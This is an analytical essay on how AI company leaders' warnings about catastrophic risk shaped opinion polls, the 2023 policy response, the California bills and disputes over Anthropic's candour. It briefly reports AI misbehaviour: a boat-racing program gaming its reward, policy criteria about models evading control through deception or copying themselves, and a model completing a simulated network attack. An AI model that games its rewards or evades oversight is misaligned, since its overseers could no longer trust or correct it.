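Fatigue is more plausible among journalists and politicians, who did hear the warnings constantly. In April 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called talk of existential risk passé, in a column that The Straits Times carried, and noted that executives were now talking about jobs and cyberattacks instead. Five months later extinction was back in the headlines, which fits Downs's view that events can revive interest in an old problem.

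Downs also thought the cycle applied mainly to problems most people don't suffer from directly. That describes extinction, but not a lost job or a data centre next door. If he was right, interest in AI may last longer this time because people now have complaints of their own.

### Whether the warnings turned people against AI

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders have repeatedly told people that AI could replace them "or worse", and now seem baffled that people believe them.

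The timing gives this some support. Concern rose by 14 points in the eight months that included the Future of Life Institute's letter and the extinction statement. But ChatGPT also became famous in those months, and many people used such a system for the first time. The warnings continued in 2024 and 2025, but concern did not rise any further on Pew's question.

In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Extinction came last of the risks reported, at 33%. If talk of extinction were the main reason for the hostility, extinction should rank higher. Leaders' warnings may still have contributed, because Amodei has warned just as loudly about jobs.

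Several other causes could explain the hostility without any speeches:

- **Jobs.** People may have seen employers cut staff or stop hiring, or fear that theirs will.
- **Data centres and electricity prices.** About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the ABC poll, gives 76% among Democrats and about half among Republicans. A household that blames a data centre for its electricity bill needs no opinion about superintelligence.
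- **Chatbot harms.** Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose with news of suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. The extinction statement had produced no such rise.
- **Hacking.** The break-ins of 2026 may explain why hacking tops the list of fears. But most people in the August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in, so it probably had little influence on wider opinion before the autumn.

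The search data are the most useful of this evidence because they show the public responding promptly to one kind of news and barely to another. But people can search for a subject without disliking it, and a warning may change opinions slowly by influencing what journalists investigate.

Politics also affects how people respond to the warnings. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%) and to call the risks of AI very serious (53% to 29% in YouGov's poll). Some of the gap may reflect loyalty to President Trump, who has called the warnings a hoax, or the distrust of company heads that Engagious found among conservatives.

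Young adults are the age group most hostile to AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Some critics worry that warnings of extinction are making young people despair, but the poll result doesn't show this, because people can disapprove of AI without being distressed by it. In a 2024 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the extinction statement.

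Climate change offers an indirect comparison. Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate Anxiety in Children and Young People* (2021). More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and distress was greater among those who thought governments were failing to respond. If AI is similar, a leader who describes the danger may cause more distress without a credible plan than with one. Comparable figures for AI are hard to find, so claims that warnings about AI are harming young people's mental health rest mostly on anecdote.

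### Comparing the experiments with the polls

An experiment can show that a message caused a change because people are randomly assigned to read it. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people had read five headlines, and the effect might have vanished by the next day. Polls cover years, but they reflect everything people heard, including replies from politicians and rival executives, so they can't show how much of the change came from the warnings.

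The two kinds of evidence are consistent if each warning has a small effect that soon fades. They are also consistent if warnings have a lasting effect but good experiences with AI, such as finding a chatbot useful at work, offset it. In the ABC poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, including some who thought it bad for society.

A better study would follow the same few thousand people for a year. Researchers would randomly assign them to receive warnings under a chief executive's name, the same warnings under a scientist's name, or no warnings, then survey everyone each month. They could see whether the messenger mattered, how long the effect lasted, and whether a sixth warning had less effect than the first.

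Even that study would not measure how a real warning spreads through other people's reactions. When Amodei publishes an essay, senators, investors and journalists read it in the same week and respond to one another, so someone who never reads it may still change his mind because his senator did.

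## The policy response of 2023 and 2024

Between May and December 2023, the White House obtained safety promises from leading AI companies and issued an executive order on AI, Britain hosted an international summit on extreme risks, and European Union negotiators agreed on rules for the most capable models. All of this followed the company heads' warnings that spring, but much of it might have happened anyway.

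### Testing for a cause in a single case

No one can observe what policy would have been in 2023 if AI executives had said less about catastrophic risk. The best available method for judging whether their warnings mattered is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking whether each step it requires left evidence. If a warning caused a policy, an official must have heard it, come to want something different because of it, and then got the government to act. Speeches, interviews, drafts and minutes may show whether this happened.

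If officials had finished the executive order before any company head spoke of catastrophe, the warnings could not have caused it. The warnings did come first, but so did many other things, so the timing proves little. A memo in which an official adds a clause because of something Altman told the Senate would nearly prove that the warnings had an effect. The lack of such a memo is only weak evidence that they had none, since governments keep most of their memos private.

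The right comparison is with a spring of 2023 in which the executives had said nothing about catastrophic risk, but ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak freely about AI's dangers were unchanged. Officials would still have invited the executives to meetings because they ran the leading companies. Musk complicates the comparison because he signed the pause letter, which would have attracted less attention without him.

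This comparison can also understate the importance of the warnings. Suppose the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the executives' warnings would each have been enough to prompt a summit. Removing any one of them would then not have prevented the summit, even if the alarm as a whole mattered.

### The sequence of events

- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- October 2022: The White House publishes a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, largely about bias, privacy and unfair automated decisions.
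- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 29 March: Britain's government proposes leaving AI to existing regulators.
- 4 April: President Biden discusses AI's risks with his science advisers.
- 24 April: Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.
- 1 May: The New York Times reports Hinton's departure from Google.
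- 4 May: The heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic visit the White House.
- 16 May: Altman testifies to the Senate.
- 24 May: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meet Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- 7 June: Sunak announces a summit on AI safety.
- 21 July: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
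- 30 October: Biden signs the executive order.
- 1–2 November: Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including rules for general-purpose models.

### What moved the White House

Biden was talking about AI's dangers before the company heads visited. Miller (2023) reported his concerns in early April in *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*. Around then, his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him ChatGPT. They asked it to explain an obscure legal case to a first grader, then to write a legal brief and a song. Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use it. According to *Arati Prabhakar*, a short profile of her, Biden's executive order on AI might not have happened without her.

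Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on the order, was more affected by a meeting that spring with campaigners from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped set up. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and his colleagues told him that AI tools would soon exploit software flaws instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said in the profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* that the meeting strengthened his belief that AI could fundamentally disrupt American life.

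*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) includes more explanations from officials. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and one weekend he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said the film gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". Biden also questioned technology executives at several gatherings, which gave them chances to influence him, but none of the officials credited them with changing his mind. Barack Obama also advised the White House on the order, according to aides in an NBC News report cited by The Blaze.

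Officials gave these accounts while promoting the order, and they had little reason to admit that industry had persuaded them. Still, the accounts fit the order Biden signed. Reed said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about home-made biological weapons. The Markup's *The Problems Biden’s AI Order Must Address* (2023) listed provisions on fraud, software flaws and labels for official content. The order also covered civil rights and workers. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden’s New AI Order* (2023) quoted a Politico report that the order ran to 111 pages and drew immediate support from both the industry and its critics.

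One part of the order did address catastrophe. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry, to require developers to report safety tests of certain very large models. The initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. The order counted a model as dangerous if, for example, it could evade human control through deception or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Company heads had warned about similar dangers, but they weren't the only possible source of these provisions. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a think tank whose head had advised Biden on technology and national security, had helped draft the order.

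The companies were more directly involved in the July commitments. At the meeting in May, officials told the four company heads to return in a month with ideas for rules, and Reed's office then worked with the companies on a text. The companies promised outside testing of their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and agreed to examine whether models could copy themselves.

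The companies helped draft the commitments, but that doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe led to them. Executives evidently didn't have to give such warnings to be invited to the May meeting or to sign in July. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting, and Meta and Amazon signed, although leaders of all three companies had played down fears of catastrophe.

In his Senate testimony, Altman asked for an agency that could license the most powerful AI systems and revoke those licences. Congress held more hearings and private forums but passed no law creating one in 2023 or 2024.

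### Downing Street and Bletchley

The evidence for an effect on policy is strongest in Britain. Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the government planned to divide responsibility for AI among existing regulators. When Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

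The extinction statement appeared six days later, and Sunak then said the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". He announced the summit the following week and quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

Other causes also contributed. The taskforce had its £100 million before Sunak met the company heads, so the government had already begun to change its policy. Boak and O'Brien noted that Sunak also wanted a prominent role for Britain. In his October speech he attributed the extinction statement to leading AI experts, so a version signed only by Hinton and other scientists might have served him just as well.

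Extinction had nonetheless become a respectable subject, as Hendrycks had hoped. After the summit, the Royal Society and three other British academies, none of which sold AI models, asked for action on both AI's immediate effects and longer-term concerns about existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*).

### The European rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the warnings of 2023 can't explain the law itself. They could have influenced the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later, but ChatGPT probably explains most of that addition. The Commission's draft regulated AI by intended use, and a chatbot has too many uses to fit that scheme.

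The origins of the law's provisions on catastrophe are harder to trace. Its preamble mentions biological weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves, and refers to "international approaches" that had identified such risks. These probably include the American commitments and the Bletchley summit, so some of the warnings may have reached European law through them. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, also quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech in September 2023, but that doesn't show that negotiators changed any clause because of it.

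### How much the warnings caused

In the table below, a link is strong if public evidence supports each step and other causes explain the result less well. It is weak if other causes explain the result better, and unknown if the records needed to judge it are missing.

| Outcome | Work under way before May 2023 | Catastrophic risk in the text | Warnings caused the policy | Warnings caused its focus on catastrophe |
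|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Little | Some of the promised tests | Weak | Unknown |
| Executive order | Biden and his staff were already studying AI | One part of a long order | Weak | Weak |
| Bletchley summit | A funded taskforce, but no announced summit | Central | Unknown | Strong |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | In the preamble and the duties on the largest models | Weak | Unknown |

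If the executives had kept quiet about catastrophic risk, Biden would very probably still have signed an order on AI, and the EU would almost certainly still have passed its Act. The companies would probably have made some voluntary commitments. Britain might have held a summit, but would have been less likely to devote it to extreme risks.

The warnings of 2023 seem to have influenced what governments discussed more than whether they acted. This judgement is based on public accounts, and drafts of the executive order or British cabinet papers could overturn it.

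### Baptists and bootleggers

Even if the warnings put catastrophic risk on governments' agendas, they could have done harm by helping companies write the rules. The usual version of this argument comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that two groups benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

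The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published a week after the extinction statement. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were company heads who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open-source models. Andreessen had his own stake in the argument, since his firm had invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, according to *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024).

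*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that public fear pushes lawmakers to act quickly on technology they don't understand, so they seek advice from the dominant companies. This can give those companies a chance to influence policy even if the fear is justified and the advice is sincere.

But Yandle's bootleggers wanted the law, so if AI companies were using fear to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have lobbied for strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition". This concession deserves some weight because it weakens the paper's case.

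### What researchers mean by capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, persuading officials to adopt a good rule is not capture, but getting a necessary rule weakened may be, even if the company responsible never tried to keep out a competitor.

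In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry would secure weak rules or none at all. The experts discussed companies using policy to affect competition in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted this was happening. One said legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost billions of dollars, since the price alone would keep most newcomers out.

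Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but they worried about its influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting as an important channel. Companies could set the agenda by publishing their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and letting officials treat those as the starting point for law. One former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law, because it would then have little more to spend while its competitors had to catch up.

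These interviews record what informed outsiders believed and don't measure how often companies succeeded. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of news reports, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They examined 100 articles, including Reuters reports from around the Bletchley summit, and identified 249 instances of what they considered mechanisms of capture. The arguments they most often found in support of capture were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and threatens the national interest. A company head who uses these arguments is usually playing down the need for rules rather than frightening people into adopting them.

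The figures depend heavily on judgement. The two people reading each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed their differences. The researchers also drew 25 articles from a collection about capture, so the sample can't show how common capture is.

Companies can also allege regulatory capture to avoid regulation. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post, describes companies that denounce a rule as a gift to incumbents because they don't want to obey it. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate accusations are sincere, and include Andreessen among their examples. A self-interested accusation can still be correct, as can a self-interested warning about AI risk.

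### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI's conduct in Europe fits the fear that rules will be too weak better than the fear that they will be too strict. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about the company's meetings with EU officials. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, should not automatically count as "high risk". That label would have brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

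OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so the documents don't show how much difference OpenAI made.

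The lobbying does not by itself make Altman a hypocrite. It took place before his 2023 testimony, and much of it concerned ordinary uses of AI. OpenAI argued, for example, that software that drafts job descriptions should not count as high risk. A person can sensibly want the most dangerous models to be licensed without wanting special rules for software like that. OpenAI also said it had commented at officials' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

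Altman's statements in May 2023 are harder to reconcile. Within weeks of asking the Senate for a licensing agency, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. Supporting an agency that did not exist required nothing of OpenAI, while the European law was close to passing.

Other companies weakened the rules without any talk of catastrophe. Mistral, whose chief executive dismisses such talk, employed Cédric O, a former French minister, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements under the EU AI Act. The specific worry about leaders who warn of disaster is that officials may trust them more and examine their amendments less closely, but no public record shows that this happened in Brussels.

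### The contest over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a better test of the companies' positions because it was a binding bill about catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In its final form, it would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

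| Company | Earlier statements | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement and asked for federal licensing | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Meta | Zuckerberg dismissed fears of a takeover | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support |
| xAI | Musk had warned of extinction for a decade | Musk supported it |

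Obsolete called the bill the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States, and judged that few of the three opponents' arguments withstood scrutiny. Four companies in the table had a leader who had warned of extinction, and two of them opposed the bill. A leader's warning was therefore a poor predictor of whether the company would accept a law, though the only companies that supported the bill had leaders who had given such warnings.

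OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive talent out of California. This was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to creating one, so OpenAI was in effect choosing no binding rules for now.

Anthropic's role was more ambiguous. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit enforcement before harm had occurred. The legislators accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain. Hays wrote that Anthropic "backed" the bill, which overstates its support.

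Critics could say that Anthropic was shaping a weak rule, and they have a good case about early enforcement. It matters more here than in most areas of law, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late for the people it killed. But the original bill had even less industry support, and Anthropic eventually leaned towards supporting a law that would have bound it. It also stated its objections in a public letter that anyone could answer, while OpenAI's paper to EU officials stayed private until Perrigo obtained it.

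### Rules that exempt small companies

SB 1047 applied only to models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train, with a lower threshold for substantial modifications of them. Biden's order and the EU Act also used computing power to identify the largest models. These thresholds weaken Andreessen's argument, because incumbents have to pay for compliance and a start-up that spends $20 million on training a model does not. A hypothetical compliance cost of $3 million would add less than 3% to the cost of training a model above the $100 million threshold.

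Small companies could still suffer indirectly, because many build products on free models released by large companies such as Meta. If Meta feared liability for what other people did with its models, it might stop releasing them, and small companies would lose access despite being exempt from the law. This is a better objection than the claim that start-ups would face the same paperwork as Google. It also means that Meta's opposition could have benefited the public as well as serving Meta's own interest in avoiding liability.

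Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Opponents, by contrast, had attacked the bill for burdening small developers. In his veto message Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he had accepted the case for acting early, whether because of the warnings or because of the many other people making the same case.

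### What lasted

The executive order depended on one president's authority and lasted less than 15 months. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios in his last days in office that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Developers no longer had to report their safety tests under it, and the voluntary commitments had never been enforceable.

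Institutions with staff and budgets survived better. Britain had turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the US government had created one too. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test models under their new names.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the high-risk label, now publishes summaries of the content it uses to train these models, as the Act requires. That duty mainly helps copyright holders and the public understand how companies build AI. The Act also kept the duties closest to the executives' warnings, which require companies to test the largest models and reduce their risks.

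In California, Wiener introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill. The new law still focused on catastrophic risk but relied mainly on disclosure and did not bring back the compulsory outside audits.

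## The backlash against Anthropic's warnings from 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's leaders have warned about AI more persistently than most of their rivals, so the company is a good case for estimating how much candour harms a company. Its sales grew enormously between May 2025 and August 2026, while critics accused it of exaggerating job losses, frightening legislators into helping it, advertising a hacking tool and turning the public against AI.

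### The jobs forecast

In May 2025 Axios published Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. American unemployment was then 4.2%, in a labour force of about 170 million, so even 10% would have meant roughly ten million more people out of work.

Amodei based the forecast on his view of the technology, not on an economic model. He expected AI to overtake people at one office task after another. Employers mostly used it to help their staff, but he thought they would start replacing staff once they saw the savings. This reasoning explains why jobs might disappear, but not why the share would be half or the period would be five years.

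David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the forecast within days on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him saying that job loss was a legitimate worry but that people were hyping it "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He paraphrased the forecast as half of white-collar jobs, leaving out "entry-level", which made it a much larger claim. Journalists did the same, and Ma (2026) still described it that way 15 months later in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*.

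Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters in Paris that June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive, but whether they do depends on demand. If AI halves the labour needed for an audit, an accounting firm needs more staff only if its clients buy more than twice as many. Huang also claimed that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie". By August Nvidia was accusing Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", as Fortune (2025) reported.

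Many economists were sceptical too. Daron Acemoglu had estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would profitably affect only about 5% of work tasks within ten years, though he relied on studies of much weaker models. In March 2026 the advisory firm Oxford Economics argued that forecasts of mass unemployment depend on a chain of assumptions. The Straits Times reported that the firm thought AI might assist workers instead of replacing them, companies might reinvest their profits, and governments would probably respond if jobs disappeared.

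The employment data so far show nothing close to Amodei's figures. In a survey of 6,000 American and European executives, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in March 2026 and cited by The Straits Times, 90% of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment over three years. But the survey counted businesses rather than workers, and it covered staff of all ages. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that, among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Amodei was worried about this group, and the decline is a real sign of trouble, but it is far smaller than the half he warned of.

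The five-year period in his forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. The warnings also make the evidence harder to interpret. Altman complained of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A famous forecast of mass layoffs makes that excuse more believable.

By June 2026 Fortune (2026) was reporting that Altman and Amodei had both withdrawn their predictions about jobs, although Amodei had only softened his.

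### "Appropriate fear"

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, based on a talk he had given in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only furniture, but with AI, Clark wrote, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature".

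Clark argued that developers do not design an AI system's behaviour in detail. PYMNTS quotes him calling the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". One of his examples was a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to steer in circles, hitting the same targets and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark feared that much more capable systems would also pursue goals their makers had not intended. He wanted companies to publish more about their systems and to listen to the public's worries.

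On 14 October Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups.

Clark's essay contained no proposal that would obviously hurt a start-up, so the accusation has to rest on Anthropic's lobbying. Amodei addressed the lobbying a week later, saying, as 404 Media reported, that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 only once the bill exempted all but the biggest developers. This answers the claim about start-ups well, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's motives were pure.

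Much of Amodei's statement had little to do with risk. He described Anthropic's work with the government, stressed how much he agreed with Vice President Vance, and cited studies finding that the company's models were not unusually politically biased. He also promised to "keep being honest and straightforward". The accusation had not silenced him, but he clearly felt he had to show that the company was loyal.

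Opinion did not divide neatly by party or attitude to AI. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Albergotti (2025) drew on years of reporting on companies in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and concluded that Clark and Amodei were sincerely concerned. But 404 Media pointed out that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would side with Sacks, because they too think such fears make the companies look powerful. Sacks also had his own interests. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and others on the White House team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology circles.

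### A model too dangerous to release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could fix their software before criminals found the same flaws.

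Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times that this looked like advertising. She pointed to Anthropic's slick video and upcoming share sale, and to GPT-2, which OpenAI also held back in 2019 and later released. She conceded that outsiders without access to the model could not judge how much Anthropic was exaggerating.

Some outsiders did have access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the institute could not say how the model would fare against a well-protected target. AISLE, a security company that sells its own AI tools, reported that much smaller models, which anyone can download, could recognise some of the flaws Mythos had found when researchers showed them the relevant code.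 Finding a flaw among millions of lines is much harder than recognising it in a short extract, however, so AISLE's result makes Mythos look less exceptional but does not show that the danger was invented.

The comparison with GPT-2 is weak. Software makers could inspect and repair the flaws Mythos found, whereas in 2019 OpenAI was mostly guessing about how people might misuse a text generator. Restricting Mythos may still have been good publicity, but Anthropic's central claim held up in outside testing.

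Holding a model back also reduces what its developer can earn from it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained the problem that June in remarks reproduced by Willison (2026). A company recovers much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a four-week delay uses up a fifth of it.

The demonstration seems to have moved officials more than the earlier essays did. In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials in May 2026 reconsidering that view after seeing a new frontier model.

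### The exchange of August 2026

The next argument began when Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, repeated a rumour on *All-In*. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had predicted Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called this "completely false", and Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Baker thanked him for setting the record straight.

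Baker then argued that the rumour mattered even if it was false, because serious people in Silicon Valley believed it and it fitted Amodei's public messages. An easily missed drawback of frank talk is that a chief executive who often says AI will concentrate power and may destroy jobs makes inaccurate stories about his ambitions more believable.

Baker's larger complaint was that Amodei had fuelled a public backlash, especially against data centres, and so endangered American leadership in AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Baker said Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should become "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

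Amodei, who rarely uses social media, answered on 15 August in two long posts. In the one on regulation, he rejected the idea that the only options are to distribute AI widely or to let a few companies and politicians control it. He wrote that courts, though they can seem elitist, protect weak people better than mob justice does, and that fair institutions could likewise restrain powerful AI companies.

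He said that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and gave several examples:

- SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.
- SB 1047 had a lower threshold, to which Anthropic objected.
- Under the federal testing that Anthropic supports, the most advanced models would face stricter tests than weaker ones.
- Anthropic wants any agreement on the pace of AI to slow the best models while letting others catch up.

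He thinks AI concentrates power anyway, because better models need more computation. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, only shifts that power towards whoever owns the most chips.

In the other post, Amodei denied that his messages had been mostly negative and blamed social media clips for making them sound gloomier than they were. His main argument, preserved in Willison (2026), was that the public's hostility was a "crisis of trust" that had been building for decades, in which people suspected companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. Amodei argued that an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer would not help, because most people would think it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

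Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI who said she disagreed with Amodei on most things, thought he was "spot on" about cancer. She added that better models would not produce cures until someone built the infrastructure to turn research into medicine.

Sacks, who had left the White House by then, was not persuaded. He noted that Amodei had not personally denied Baker's story. Amodei had also endorsed Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, through which the American securities industry polices its brokers. Sacks argued that such a body would really be a government agency and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in a similar queue for testing while China moved ahead without one.

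Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that most people are glad somebody licenses drivers. He added that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000.

### Whether the proposals favour Anthropic

The adviser Eric Miller had argued against Amodei's proposals in July, in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He said that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a start-up with ten employees could not comply with complicated rules. But the exemptions Amodei listed would cover that start-up. The objection applies better to a company just above the threshold, which would have to start paying for compliance just as it began to threaten Anthropic commercially.

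Sacks's worry about a queue is more practical, but a queue would hurt the leading companies too. In the earlier example, a company whose model waits four weeks loses a fifth of its most profitable period. It recovers some of that loss if its rivals' next models also have to wait, because its own model then stays ahead for longer. A challenger exempt from testing would gain ground during the wait. Amodei is therefore probably right that such rules would burden Anthropic more than small companies, if the exemptions remain in place and the testers have enough staff.

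### Whether he turned the public against AI

Baker's claim about data centres is partly testable. Fortune (2026) reported that three polling organisations dated the change in opinion to February and March 2026, when opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. The change came nine months after the jobs forecast, which suggests that the forecast alone did not cause it. But it came only weeks after Amodei repeated the forecast in his January essay, so the timing does not rule out that he contributed.

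The complaints point to other causes. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* likewise attributed the hostility to harms growing faster than the industry could deal with them.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that in June Amodei described opposition to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he was right, his own public prediction that half of entry-level office jobs would be lost probably contributed to those anxieties. In August he claimed only that warnings were not the main cause, which is easier to defend.

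His remedy is also uncertain. Covid vaccines brought large benefits quickly, yet Pew found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Political disputes over the pandemic explain much of that fall, but AI is also the subject of many political disputes.

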